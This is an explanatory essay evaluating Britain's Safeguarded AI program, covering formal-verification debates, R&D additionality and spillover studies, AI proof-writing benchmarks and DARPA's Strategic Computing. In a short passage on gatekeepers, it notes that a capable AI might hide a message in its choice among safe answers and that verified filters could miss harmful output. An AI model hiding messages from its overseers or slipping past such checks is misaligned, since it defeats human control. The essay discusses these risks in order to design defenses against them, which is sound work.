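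Both sides have used viruses as a test case. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body's 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Ammann thinks a much smaller calculation would be enough, one that checks whether any protein of the virus could get it into a human cell through any protein on the cell's surface. If none could, the virus can't infect people. She acknowledges that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies and is beyond current methods. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

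Omohundro suggests leaving the biology out of the proof. A DNA synthesis machine could make only sequences on a list approved by a safety board, and engineers would have to prove only that nobody could bypass the list. This is far more practical. But the proof would cover only whether the machine sticks to the list, and public safety would depend on the board's judgment, which is part of *q*.

Guarantees may also hold only for short periods, as Dickson predicts, but that may not matter much if the system has a good backup controller. In a design Ammann describes, the verifier checks only that the backup could still return the system to safety after the main controller's next two steps. If it couldn't, the backup takes over at once. This works only where engineers understand the backup well and know which states it can recover from.

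Measurements could settle much of this disagreement for a particular system. Engineers would publish the ranges their model allows, run the system and record every time a measured value fell outside them. If a grid controller acts once a second, a full year with no values outside the ranges would support an error rate of at most about one in ten million per second, provided errors in different seconds were independent. The earlier grid example used that same rate, and it still left far more risk than the proof itself allowed. Operators would also have to report whether the guarantee was tight enough to change any decision.

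#### Defining harm

Dickson doubts that anyone could specify misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that harm is vague. They also warn that an easily measured substitute may match people's judgment in normal conditions but stop doing so once a capable AI system optimizes for it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

Their main answer is to specify less. Engineers can require that the car as a whole not hit anything, even though nobody can write down exactly what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Ammann similarly recommends ruling out specific dangerous states in settings such as power grids and supply chains. She doesn't think the approach suits chatbots, because language is too open-ended.

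This makes the plan more believable and also less ambitious. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates discuss closed, well-understood settings when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but powerful general AI when arguing that they are necessary. The complaint is fair, although Ammann makes a narrower claim that securing infrastructure would limit the damage a hostile AI could do. That claim doesn't depend on guaranteeing that a chatbot is safe. Hatfield-Dodds also proposed a good test, which is to specify safety for a biology laboratory so that dangerous work is blocked and legitimate research is not. Independent experts could list hundreds of permitted and forbidden cases before seeing the specification, then count how many forbidden cases it allowed and how many permitted ones it blocked.

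#### Verified software and unverified AI

Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but says it doesn't replace work on the safety of AI systems themselves, and that it's impossible to reason formally about the numbers inside a large model. Ammann largely agrees about the numbers. In her plan, the model must submit a proof of safety with each action it proposes, and a simple gatekeeper blocks any action whose proof fails, so nobody has to prove anything about the model itself.

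The usefulness of a safety guarantee depends on what the gatekeeper checks. In one of ARIA's example targets, the proof would establish that everything an AI system produces must pass through a series of filters before it reaches a user or another program. Because the proof would not cover whether the filters recognize harmful output, a company could truthfully call this a verified safety system even if the filters missed half of that output.

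A very capable AI might also hide a message in its choice among several safe answers. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so the AI can choose only whether to give it. One reader asked what share of economically valuable work could meet this condition, and a critic of a related proposal expected AI under such restrictions to be "cripplingly uncompetitive". Researchers could test this by giving an AI system the same tasks with and without a gatekeeper, then comparing how much useful work it finished and how many planted dangerous actions got through.

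#### A bet on a lock

The two sides have agreed on one test. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) proposed designing a mechanical lock and proving that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds bet Goldhaber $10,000 against $1,000 that this wouldn't happen. Goldhaber loses if, by the end of 2026, there is no verified design or nobody has made at least three locks that match it. If the locks exist, experts who have seen the design will have until the end of 2027 to try to pick them.

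The bet's terms are good because they distinguish a proof on paper from a physical lock that survives an attack. But even a lock is hard to specify. Other readers immediately asked what counted as picking, and whether a robot that took the key from its owner's pocket would qualify. Goldhaber later put his chances of winning below 10% because no relevant project had started. If he loses for that reason, the result will show that few people wanted to build such a lock, but very little about whether one is possible. The skeptics would have much better evidence if an expert opened a finished lock by a method that its proof did not cover.

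## How much would have happened without the program?

AI companies would probably have made proofs easy to write without any guaranteed-safety program. They have weaker reasons to pay for public specifications, shared tools, attacks by independent testers, and the slow work of getting infrastructure operators to use verified software. A program can claim more credit for progress in those areas.

*Additionality* is the part of a result that would not have happened, or would have happened later, without the program. Evaluators can only estimate it, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. A team that wins a grant and builds a verified SSH server might have built it anyway with a company's money, or a rival might have built one a few months later. Evaluators can compare winners with applicants who narrowly missed or with similar firms that got no grant, or they can ask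 when the result would otherwise have arrived.

### Near misses and similar firms

Comparing winners with losers overstates a funder's effect, because funders try to pick applicants who would do well anyway. The US Energy Department's grants to small businesses allow a fairer comparison. In each competition, officials rank about ten applicants without knowing how many will win. A separate office then decides how many awards to make, usually one or two. The lowest-ranked winner and the highest-ranked loser should therefore be much alike, and which of them gets the money is largely luck.

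In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) used these rankings to show that a first grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. An earlier version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), reports that a $150,000 grant raised this chance from 10% to 19% and the chance of earning any revenue from 52% to 63%. So if 19 of 100 winners raised venture capital, about nine of them would not have done so without the grant. Second grants of up to $1 million seemed to add little or nothing, though those estimates were imprecise.

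The officials' rankings did not predict which firms would succeed, so investors were probably not treating a grant as a seal of approval, the way Steven Chu thought they did at ARPA-E. Howell argues that the first grant paid for a prototype, which let investors see that the technology worked.

A later report for the department, Howell's *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy and Fossil Energy SBIR Programs* (2019), found that winners had about 19% more employees and 15% more revenue than they would have had otherwise. The report had no data on whether anyone used the technology. *The causal effects of R&D grants* applied the near-miss method to a European grant scheme modeled on the American one and also found sizable effects on investment, innovation and later private funding.

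Near-miss studies estimate a grant's effect on firms close to the cutoff. The effect may be smaller for the best applicants if they had other offers. These studies can also overstate the total benefit if investors who back winners would otherwise have backed different firms. Howell saw no sign that winners hurt the losing applicants, but could not tell whether the grants increased investment in energy start-ups overall.

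ARPA-E doesn't publish rankings, and its program directors choose projects largely on their own judgment, so Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020) had to find comparable firms. Their paper, *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, compares 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with rejected applicants whom the agency had publicly encouraged, start-ups funded by another Energy Department office, and other clean-technology start-ups. The comparison covered 1,287 firms and adjusted for each firm's age, field, earlier patents and earlier venture capital.

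ARPA-E's start-ups later filed patents at about twice the rate of similar firms, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 3.2 times. They did not do measurably better as businesses. After 2010, 52% of them raised venture capital, compared with 40% of the other clean-technology start-ups, but that gap was within the margin of error once Goldstein and colleagues adjusted for the firms' different starting points. ARPA-E's start-ups were also no more likely to survive, find a buyer or go public.

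ARPA-E looks much better when its winners are compared with rejected applicants, which raised venture capital at roughly a tenth of the rate of other clean-technology start-ups. But only 18% of the rejected firms had venture capital before 2010, compared with 56% of the winners, and the directors may have seen other strengths in the winners that no database records. The bias could also run the other way. If ARPA-E attracts unusually risky projects, winners that merely keep up with the rest of the industry may owe a great deal to the agency. With 25 firms, the study is too small to settle this, and its results are consistent with ARPA-E's start-ups raising anywhere from 0.7 to 5 times as much venture capital as similar firms. Private investors did put in $1.8bn after ARPA-E's money, but that is poor evidence that the agency caused the investment.

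### Does public money replace private money?

Terence Kealey, who complained that DARPA had refused to be audited, also believes that public research money drives out private money. About 40% of ARIA's funding goes outside universities, often to start-ups. Citing data from Germany, Kealey told Grove that such grants might replace companies' own research.

Kealey made the general case against government funding of science in *The Case against Public Science* (Cato Unbound, 2013). Britain led the world economy in the nineteenth century, and the United States then overtook it, while both governments spent little on science. Long-run growth did not speed up in either country when its government began to spend heavily. A 2003 OECD study found that business-funded research raised growth and government-funded research did not.

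The historical argument is weak because nobody knows how growth would have gone without public research. Easy discoveries may have been running out at the same time. The OECD study is better evidence, but a reply to matt_black's question *Does government funded R&D promote economic growth* (2015), on a question-and-answer site, quotes the study's conclusion that the finding on business research should not "be overplayed". One reason given is that the benefits of public research in fields such as defense and health are hard to measure.

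Governments may also favor industries that are already growing or in trouble, which distorts simple comparisons. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) avoids this problem by using changes in defense budgets. Wars, elections and terrorist attacks move those budgets for reasons that have little to do with any industry's prospects, and the changes affect aerospace far more than textiles. A 10% rise in government-funded research led to a 5% to 6% rise in privately funded research, both across 26 industries in OECD countries and among French firms.

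Other results fall between these positions. *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies* (2016), which pooled many earlier studies, rejected crowding out but found no evidence that subsidies led firms to spend substantially more of their own money. Aristei, Sterlacchini and Venturini found much the same for manufacturers in the largest EU countries between 2007 and 2009. These results suggest that a pound of public money buys about a pound of extra research. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) gives Kealey more support. In its data, inventions from universities and public institutes replaced companies' own and reduced demand for corporate research, although people trained at universities helped firms innovate.

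Kealey's claim is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it could hold in a particular field. Moretti and colleagues explain that crowding out is likely where specialists are scarce, because a public program then mostly hires people away from private employers. Experts in formal verification have long been scarce, but ARIA expects its three to six cybersecurity teams to have two to four people each. That is at most 24 people, too few to use up the field's supply of experts.

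A grant's effect also depends on its design. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of US Air Force competition that ran at the same time. Awards increased commercial innovation and military adoption when firms could suggest their own ideas. When the Air Force specified what it wanted, awards had no positive effect on new technology and made firms more dependent on the program. ARIA's cybersecurity call is closer to the first kind because teams propose their own targets, although ARIA has to approve them.

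### What is an earlier arrival worth?

Most research programs speed up results that would have come anyway. Kealey asked whether DARPA had "pushed the technology faster than it would otherwise have gone". Without DARPA, someone would probably still have built a network like the internet, only later. Paul Baran at the RAND Corporation and Donald Davies at Britain's National Physical Laboratory independently developed packet switching, the method of splitting messages into small blocks that DARPA's network relied on. Their example reduces DARPA's share of the credit, but it doesn't support Kealey's case against public research, because both men worked for institutions that depended on government money.

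Suppose a new capability is worth £100m a year and a program makes it available 18 months early. The program has added a year and a half of benefits:

£100m × 1.5 = £150m.

Discounting, which gives later benefits less weight, lowers this only slightly. A promoter might instead credit the program with the capability's value for all time. At a discount rate of 3.5% a year, that is £100m ÷ 0.035, or about £2.9bn, which is about 19 times too much.

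The answer depends heavily on what would have happened otherwise:

| Without the program, someone else delivers the capability | Value the program added |
|---|---|
| Six weeks later | About £12m |
| 18 months later | About £150m |
| 18 months later with 80% probability, never with 20% | About £690m |
| Never | About £2.9bn |

In the third row, more than four-fifths of the value comes from the one-in-five chance that nobody else would ever have done the work. An evaluator should state that probability openly, because a small change in it affects the result more than refining the estimate of the delay.

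Finishing one part of a project sooner doesn't help if another part determines when the result can be used. If a verified firewall is ready 18 months early but the regulator won't accept any such product until 2032, the public gains nothing from the earlier finish.

### AI-written proofs

The benchmark that ARIA cited is *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025). It reported success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to an automatic solver, while Lean needs every step.

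Bursuc and colleagues also reported that success on an older Dafny test, in which the AI only fills in missing proof hints, had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) shows that this overstates the gain, because the 96% counts every task that at least one of several models solved. The 68% should be compared with the best single model's score, which was about 89%.

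Progress since then has been much faster. VeriContest, a benchmark published in May 2026, contains 1,007 programming-contest problems in the language Rust. In its proof-writing task, the AI gets both the specification and the program. The best model at the time produced a valid Verus proof on its first attempt for 14% of problems. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,007 in Lean. The run took about 35 hours and cost $1,792, with a median of $1.20 per proof. A second run, which tried a cheaper model first, proved all of them again for a recorded $643.

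The jump from 14% to 100% exaggerates the improvement, because the earlier models had one attempt and Opus 5.5 could test drafts in Lean without limit. But 71% of its proofs passed the first official check. In Verus, it also proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, so the switch to Lean can't explain most of the gain. Models from both Anthropic and OpenAI proved nearly all of a sample of ten theorems. Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 had proved none of those it tried, while its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten at every setting but the lowest.

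Contest problems are short and self-contained, so these prices may not apply to large systems. ARIA lets its teams budget up to £200,000 for computing in each eight-week cycle, more than a hundred times the cost of the main VeriContest run. But tests and commercial use are moving toward real software. The benchmark in *P³* (2026) uses code libraries from GitHub, while many earlier benchmarks used short exercises. Asymptotic, the company where Serbanuta and colleagues work, has used its verifier on code for the Solana blockchain since June 2026.

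AI developers made most of this progress for their own reasons. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reached a similar conclusion a year earlier, when the agency dropped a planned machine-learning award because it expected many of the capabilities "to come online soon by default". If a program now reports that its AI can prove a large set of theorems, evaluators should first check whether a commercial model could do the same a month later.

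### What companies may not supply

Asymptotic's proof search was cheap partly because other people had already supplied the specifications and shared tools. Experts had reviewed VeriContest's specifications, and Asymptotic's verifier uses the Lean language and adapted versions of two existing translation tools.

Specifications may also become easier to write. In May the best model wrote an acceptable one from a plain-English description for 48% of VeriContest's problems on its first attempt, and newer models would probably do better. But they lack information about what a particular system needs. *AxDafny* (2026), which describes an AI system that writes verified programs, shows how much a specification can omit. Of 52 programs that the system verified for medium-difficulty contest problems, only six passed the contest's own tests, while 44 were too slow and two used too much memory. Translating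 the programs into Python for the tests may have slowed them down, but the proofs did not guarantee any particular speed. A grid operator knows how quickly a controller must respond but has little reason to write that down for others to use.

Economists usually justify public funding by arguing that companies do too little research because competitors can copy it cheaply. Kealey answers that copying is expensive, citing a study of 48 products in which it cost 65% as much as the original invention. His point is fair for chemicals and machinery, where much of the know-how is in people's heads, but less persuasive for a published specification and proof, which anyone can download, check by running the checker, and reuse, as the HACMS researchers did with seL4. Adapting a proof to a new system still takes skill, but AI is making that cheaper too.

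Companies pay for verification when mistakes would directly cost them money, as with blockchain software, where a flaw can let a thief take funds immediately. The operator of a water system or power grid bears only part of the harm from a failure, and the public bears the rest. Private demand for verification is therefore likely to be weakest in the infrastructure ARIA most wants to protect. ARIA has also found that the behavior of computer chips is often described only in prose manuals hundreds of pages long. A formal version would help everyone who verifies software for a chip, so each company can reasonably wait for someone else to write it.

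It is harder to tell whether shared tools would have been built without the program. ARIA says leading AI companies are eager for new kinds of tasks to train their models on, and it plans to release its toolkit as open source for them to use. But companies that want these tasks also have a reason to build such tools themselves. If several of them do, ARIA's version may add little, unless it becomes a common standard that the companies would not have agreed on by themselves.

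Companies also buy security testing, but they can keep embarrassing reports private. ARIA has set aside £2m to £3m for its own red team, and this work therefore adds the most if the reports become public.

Adoption is the part least likely to happen without the program, as the slow spread of HACMS's methods suggests. If ARIA's contacts persuade a water company to install a verified firewall in 2028, the agency will deserve more credit for that than for proving a much harder theorem that a commercial model was about to prove anyway.

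ARIA could measure some of this while the work is under way. In each cycle, it could give an ordinary commercial AI agent the same target as a funded team, without the team's help, and repeat the attempt with newer models until one succeeded. The delay between the team's success and the agent's would be a direct estimate of how far ahead the team was. ARIA could also check in 2029 whether the applicants it narrowly rejected had built their targets anyway. With so few teams to compare, an evaluator would have to rely mainly on completion dates. Even if five of six funded teams and two of six rejected ones had finished, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

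## How should partial results and spillovers be counted?

A program that misses its main goal can still produce useful tools, trained people and knowledge. Evaluators should count these, but separately from the main goal and by rules they choose before the results are in. Otherwise a supporter can make almost any failure look like a success by searching long enough for something good that came after it.

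*Spillovers* are benefits that reach people or fields the program did not fund or target. They are a large part of the case for public research, but they are easy to exaggerate. Dyevre (2024) mentions vertical farming, which builds on NASA's methods for growing plants in space, but notes that many people regard such success stories as cherry-picked.

### Realized, option and knowledge benefits

The most useful framework comes from the National Research Council's *Energy Research at DOE* (2001), a review that Congress ordered of the US Energy Department's research since 1978. A committee studied 39 programs and sorted their benefits by asking whether the technology worked and whether anyone had a reason to use it:

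- **Realized benefits** come from finished technology that makes sense to use under current prices and rules.
- **Option benefits** come from finished technology that would make sense only if conditions changed. One process for turning coal into liquid fuel would pay only if oil stayed well above $30 or $40 a barrel.
- **Knowledge benefits** are everything else. They include lessons from unfinished and failed projects, and from working technology that nobody will ever have a reason to use.

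A verified power grid controller would bring realized benefits if an operator ran it. It would bring option benefits if it were ready but the regulator did not yet accept proofs. If the proof method worked for ten substations but failed for a thousand, the program would have produced only knowledge.

A prototype can count as an option benefit if only the normal work of turning it into a product remains. But the committee doubted that magnetohydrodynamics, a way of generating electricity from coal, had any option value, because the department ended the program before the technology was fully developed.

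The knowledge category is the weak point. The committee found that every technology the department funded had added something to the stock of knowledge. If every program does, then producing knowledge doesn't distinguish a good program from a bad one. An evaluator should ask exactly what the researchers learned and who has used it since.

The committee also kept economic, environmental and security benefits separate instead of adding them up. Ruegg and Jordan (2010) describe a later method, used for the department's efficiency and renewable energy programs, that adds knowledge as a fourth class of benefit.

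### A few large winners

The 39 programs cost about $13bn and produced about $40bn in realized economic benefits, according to the announcement reprinted in International Information Programs' *National Research Council Survey on U.S. Energy Efficiency Programs* (2001). Nearly three-quarters of the benefits came from three programs that improved refrigerator compressors, the electronics in fluorescent lights, and window glass, and together cost about $11m. The other 36 programs therefore returned roughly $10bn on roughly $13bn, which is a loss unless their other benefits are also counted.

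Those other benefits were also concentrated. The committee valued the environmental gains at $60bn to $90bn, and the largest gain came from one program that reduced nitrogen oxide pollution. The National Research Council thought nobody could have predicted which projects would "hit the jackpot". The average return of three to one is therefore a poor guide to what any single program will achieve.

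The $11m of research was only one cause of the nearly $30bn of benefits. According to the National Academies' case study, compressors became 50% more efficient between 1980 and 1989 and cost $3 to $8 more each to make. Government efficiency standards then ensured that manufacturers across the country used the three technologies. In most of its cases, the committee found no reliable way to calculate the department's share of the credit, so it relied on conservative judgment.

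How the department managed its research also mattered. Its fossil fuel programs of 1978 to 1986, when it rushed from laboratory experiments to huge synthetic fuel plants, returned $3.4bn on $6.0bn. The programs of 1986 to 2000 took smaller steps and returned $7.4bn on $4.5bn. The committee concluded that forcing technology onto a market with no economic reason to adopt it had not worked. Any program that plans to find users after it has finished the proofs may face the same problem.

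### Measuring spillovers

Case studies find only the spillovers that somebody already knows about. In *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, Myers and Lanahan (2022) looked for undocumented ones. They studied the Energy Department's grants to small businesses. Howell had already measured how these grants affected the winners. Some states automatically give winners extra money to help young companies in general, not because of any technology's prospects, so the extra money is close to random.

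Myers and Lanahan compared technologies that had received the same federal funding but different windfalls. They used software to match each grant topic to patents with similar wording, then counted later patents from everyone, including companies with no visible link to the grant winners. For every patent the winners produced, others produced three more. Many of these were for technologies quite different from those the grants had targeted.

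About 60% of the spillovers stayed in the United States, so about 1.2 of the three extra patents went abroad. Whether to count those depends on whose benefits the evaluator wants to measure. The National Research Council counted only benefits to the United States. A British minister might count only benefits to Britain, while someone who cares about AI safety worldwide would count all three patents.

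An earlier version of the study, summarized in the National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5*, shows how much the result depends on the counting rule. The table gives the public cost of one additional patent.

| Whose patents count | Only patents close to the grant's topic | Loosely related patents too |
|---|---|---|
| Grant winners | $3.5m | $1.05m |
| Everyone in the United States | $2.3m | $0.3m |

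The grants are the same in all four cells, but the cost per patent varies almost twelvefold. The figures are also imprecise. The $2.3m figure, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from $1.4m to $6.3m.

Some spillovers were negative. For each patent that winners produced, inventors in states without a winner produced 0.6 to 0.8 fewer patents in the same technologies, perhaps because they expected to lose and gave up. An evaluator who looked only at the winners' neighbors would have overstated the benefit.

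In their study of defense research, Moretti and colleagues found that public research money attracts private money, that the additional private research raised productivity, and that government research in one country increased private research in the same industry in other countries. These findings are averages for whole industries and large budgets. They make it more believable that a program has spillovers, but they can't show whether any particular program had them.

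### What patents and productivity figures miss

Neither kind of study would measure much of what a guaranteed-safety program produces. Developers who give away a proof checker have no sales to report and usually no patent. If the tool saves its users time, their productivity may rise, but productivity statistics don't identify the cause. Patent counts also don't distinguish research that makes software safer from research that makes it faster. Myers, Lanahan and Johnson (2025), in *Small Business Innovation Applied to National Needs*, recommend that evaluators examine what gets invented as well as who invents it.

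The National Research Council valued DOE-2, a stand-alone program that simulates a building's energy use, by looking at how people used it. The committee listed its uses in designing buildings, setting standards and studying peak electricity demand. An evaluator could value a proof tool the same way, by finding out which systems people have verified with it and what they would have used instead.

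Trained people are harder to value. Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues (2025) point out in *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists?* that if the supply of inventors is fixed, research funding may mainly raise their wages. A program that hires forty existing experts in formal verification would report the same number of people as one that trains forty newcomers, but it has only moved them from other work, while training newcomers increases the supply.

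Shared services can also matter more than any single discovery. In the 1980s DARPA supported MOSIS, which made custom chips for researchers at much lower cost, and DARPA also helped AI laboratories get expensive computers, as Good Science Project's *Strategic Computing's Machine Acquisition Program* describes. The benefit of such a service is spread over hundreds of projects, and few of the researchers who use it will credit it.

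### Strategic Computing

DARPA's Strategic Computing program, which ran from 1983 to 1993, is a good test of these rules because it missed its main goal and people still disagree about its value. It aimed to create machine intelligence by advancing chips, computers and AI together. The program's plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), promised three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. DARPA expected to spend about $600m in the first five years.

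In *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) put the final cost at $1,000,417,775.68 and identify software as the weakest part. Computers became much faster, but researchers never found a general way to build "expert systems", programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning. Each one needed custom work, though some did reach military and commercial use.

The program's main technical achievement was massively parallel computing, in which many processors work on a problem at once. DARPA's funding helped convince skeptics that the approach had a future, but few people knew how to program the machines. Alex Roland describes them as a poor fit for most AI methods of the time, which worked through problems one step at a time. Thinking Machines, which made the best-known ones, filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

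DARPA ended the program quietly, and its directors never mention it to Congress among the agency's successes. Yet most of the people who worked on it believed it had made a historic contribution. These judgments can differ partly because the program had two goals from the start. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, sold the program to Washington by emphasizing specific applications. Robert Kahn, who conceived it, thought trying to predict applications was futile and mainly wanted to advance the underlying technology.

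The verdict depends on which benefits count:

| Rule for counting | What it includes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The original goal | Machine intelligence from connected advances in chips, computers and AI | Failure |
| Realized benefits by 2003 | Some custom software; parallel computers bought mostly with government money | Poor return on $1bn |
| Option benefits in 1993 | Parallel computers that worked but needed better software | Possibly large |
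| Knowledge benefits | Evidence that faster computers alone would not make expert systems general | Real, but hard to price |
| Everything that later used parallel computing | Much of modern computing, including today's AI | Enormous success |

A promoter would choose the last row, and it has some basis in fact. War on the Rocks recounts that Strategic Computing's founders believed AI needed far more computing power and that parallel processors would supply it. Today's AI does run on highly parallel chips, but those chips grew largely out of graphics processors that companies developed for video games. Strategic Computing may deserve credit for bringing parallel computing forward by some years, but not for the whole field. Gwern suggests in *ARPA and SCI* that many of the program's goals were premature. If so, more money in the 1980s could not have produced today's results.

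In *Computer technology*, a 2003 review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, John Alic argued that calling the program a failure would be misleading. New military systems take 15 or 20 years to reach the field, and the internet grew for decades before most people heard of it. But Alic also reported that the program had produced few civilian spin-offs so far, and that 90% of Thinking Machines' computers had gone to federal agencies or defense contractors. Waiting longer doesn't by itself settle whether the program succeeded, because each year brings more benefits but also more people who can claim credit for them.

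Another gap Alic noticed is that the book doesn't report what DARPA and other agencies were spending on similar work before the program began. Without that baseline, nobody can say how much the extra money added. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, wonders what would have happened if the program had supported networks instead of AI, since Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same period with almost no funding.

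DARPA commissioned the book, and the office in charge wanted Roland and Shiman to rely mainly on interviews with insiders. The historians insisted on using documents as well, and they spent months negotiating over who would control the findings. A later office director decided that a favorable history would look like a whitewash and an unfavorable one would help DARPA's enemies, and the funding ended before the book was finished. An agency that waits until a program has ended to decide how to evaluate it will be tempted to base that decision on how the findings could affect its reputation.

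### Rules against flattering accounts

Programs should name their expected spillovers in advance, specifically enough that evaluators can check them. The 1983 plan for Strategic Computing aimed to build up a base of engineers who understood machine intelligence, and anyone could have counted them later. On civilian spin-offs, it said only that readers should not underestimate their effect on the economy, which no result could have contradicted. Evaluators should also record unexpected benefits, but list them separately, because a search for benefits after the fact will usually find some.

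The National Research Council was even stricter about accidental improvements to unrelated technologies, which it counted only if there was a strong case that this line of research produced more of them than other research would. Almost any $1bn spent on computer science research will lead to something useful, so only the benefits beyond what other research would have produced are a reason to have chosen this program.

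Evaluators should count each benefit once. When a technology made it cheaper to meet a fixed pollution limit, the committee counted the saving only as an economic benefit, because the air was no cleaner. A guaranteed-safety program could count the same benefit three times by listing an engineer's skill, the tool she built with it and the start-up that sells the tool as separate results.

They should also compare each benefit with what would have happened otherwise. The committee compared each new technology with the best alternative on the market rather than the average product in use. The Energy Department had not done this for its energy-saving windows, and it overstated their benefits. The committee also assumed that a successful program had brought its technology to market five years early, unless there was good reason to think nobody else would have developed it. Five years is a convention,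 not a measurement, and it is probably much too long for AI tools in 2026. But a default puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims more.

The count should also include burdens on users and harms. Installing and learning a new technology takes time and money, and some technologies do damage. For instance, a well-sealed building saves energy but can have worse air inside. A verified component could do harm if its owner trusted the proof so much that they stopped testing the rest of the system.

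By-products should never change the verdict on a program's main goal. If the program failed at that goal, readers need to be able to see the failure and, separately, what else the program produced.

### A ledger for an imagined program

Suppose a £50m program set out to produce a verified controller for a regional power grid and failed. It left a free proof tool, a verified component that filters messages to industrial equipment, and forty trained engineers, all mentioned in its original plan. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity there is no discounting.

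The program's promoter counts ten years of benefits:

- The tool saves its users £4m a year in labor, or £40m.
- The component prevents £3m a year in losses from cyberattacks, or £30m.
- Each engineer produces £20,000 a year more than before, or £8m for all forty.

The total is £78m, so the promoter announces that the program has more than paid for itself. An evaluator who applies the rules gets a very different result:

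| By-product | Promoter | Evaluator | Evaluator's calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof tool | £40m | £1.5m | A commercial tool would have saved £3m of the £4m, and an equally good free one would have appeared two years later: 2 × £1m, minus £0.5m for users' training |
| Verified component | £30m | £4.5m | An ordinary filter would have prevented half the losses, and a similar component would have arrived five years later: 5 × £1.5m, minus £2.5m for installation and £0.5m for an outage it caused |
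| Forty engineers | £8m | £0.5m | Only 15 would not have learned these skills anyway, and ten of those work on the tool or the component, already counted above: 5 engineers × £20,000 × 5 years |
| **Total** | **£78m** | **£6.5m** | |

The promoter's total is twelve times the evaluator's, although they agree about what the program produced. Most of the difference comes from the evaluator's assumptions about what would have happened without the program, so the evaluator should publish those assumptions and let others change them.

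The ledger should have a separate line for options. Suppose the component would also suit power companies, but their regulator doesn't accept proofs as evidence. £43.5m of the program's cost remains uncovered. If a rule change would bring another £60m in net benefits, the chance of that change would have to be at least 73% for the program to break even on average. A supporter who thinks the chance is that high can say so and explain why.

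Under "knowledge", the evaluator might write that the proof method worked for networks of up to 80 substations, that the team published its failed attempts, and that two other groups have since changed their plans because of those failures. This knowledge could turn out to be the program's most valuable result, but any estimate of its value would be guesswork.

People may disagree about whether some effects are benefits or harms. If AI companies use ARIA's toolkit to train their models, people who want more capable AI would count any resulting improvement as a benefit, while people who think AI is advancing too fast might count it as a harm. The evaluator should describe such an effect without counting it as either.

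Much of the information for a ledger like this is easy to collect during a program but nearly impossible to reconstruct afterward. Managers could ask each engineer on arrival what job they would otherwise have taken, and each organization that adopts a tool what it would have used instead.

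## How has Britain's Safeguarded AI program done against its own goals?

By early December 2026, Safeguarded AI had met none of the six main goals in its 2024 plan. Two remain open, and ARIA has replaced two and abandoned two. The program runs until the end of 2027, so it hasn't failed yet. But ARIA has changed the plan so much that the program could now meet its new goals without coming close to the original ones.

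### The promises of 2024

Dalrymple named three claims that skeptics make about guaranteed safety, and gave each of the program's three technical areas the job of refuting one:

- **Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world.** The program would build a tool with which experts who aren't mathematicians, such as grid engineers, could model their own systems and write specifications for them.
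- **Training an AI system that provably meets such a specification wouldn't pay.** The program would train a controller for an important, complex system, with proven limits on the probability of harm. In simulation, it would perform better and cope better with trouble than controllers without proofs.
- **Nobody would use such a system even if it existed.** The program would get an organization to run one in production.

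By the end of the program, Dalrymple also wanted a demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as balancing a power grid or managing a supply chain. AI would have to beat existing operations on performance and robustness, in a setting where using it fully would be worth billions of pounds.

These are good goals for an evaluator because it would be clear if the program missed them. Running a controller and its rivals in the same simulation shows whether it beats them. Under the plan, the application teams were to build the benchmarks for the machine-learning team, so that team would not grade its own work.

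Dalrymple had two other goals. He wanted a scientific consensus that AI with quantitative guarantees is a viable line of research, and he hoped this would lead companies and governments to agree to use the most powerful AI only behind verified safeguards.

Dalrymple thought agreement might follow because of a simple game-theoretic model. He assumed that people at the time believed the safe route would take 30 years to develop and earn 3% of what unrestricted AI would, which would give nobody a reason to sign up. If they believed it would take less than 15 years and earn more than 5%, each would do best by cooperating, provided the others did too. He expected a successful program to move opinion to about 13 years and 6%. A survey of the same experts in 2024 and 2027 could have tested that prediction.

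### How the plan changed

Dalrymple loosened the definition of a guarantee within months. He had wanted the machine-learning team to prove limits on the probability of harm, but after hearing from outside experts in 2024, he also accepted weaker methods, down to level 7 on the verifier scale. He also moved up the first funding for application teams so that the toolmakers would know early what users needed.

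#### The machine-learning award

ARIA had planned to give £18m, almost a third of the budget, to one nonprofit that would do the machine-learning research. It first funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. The winner was to work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027 toward technical milestones it would agree with ARIA at the outset.

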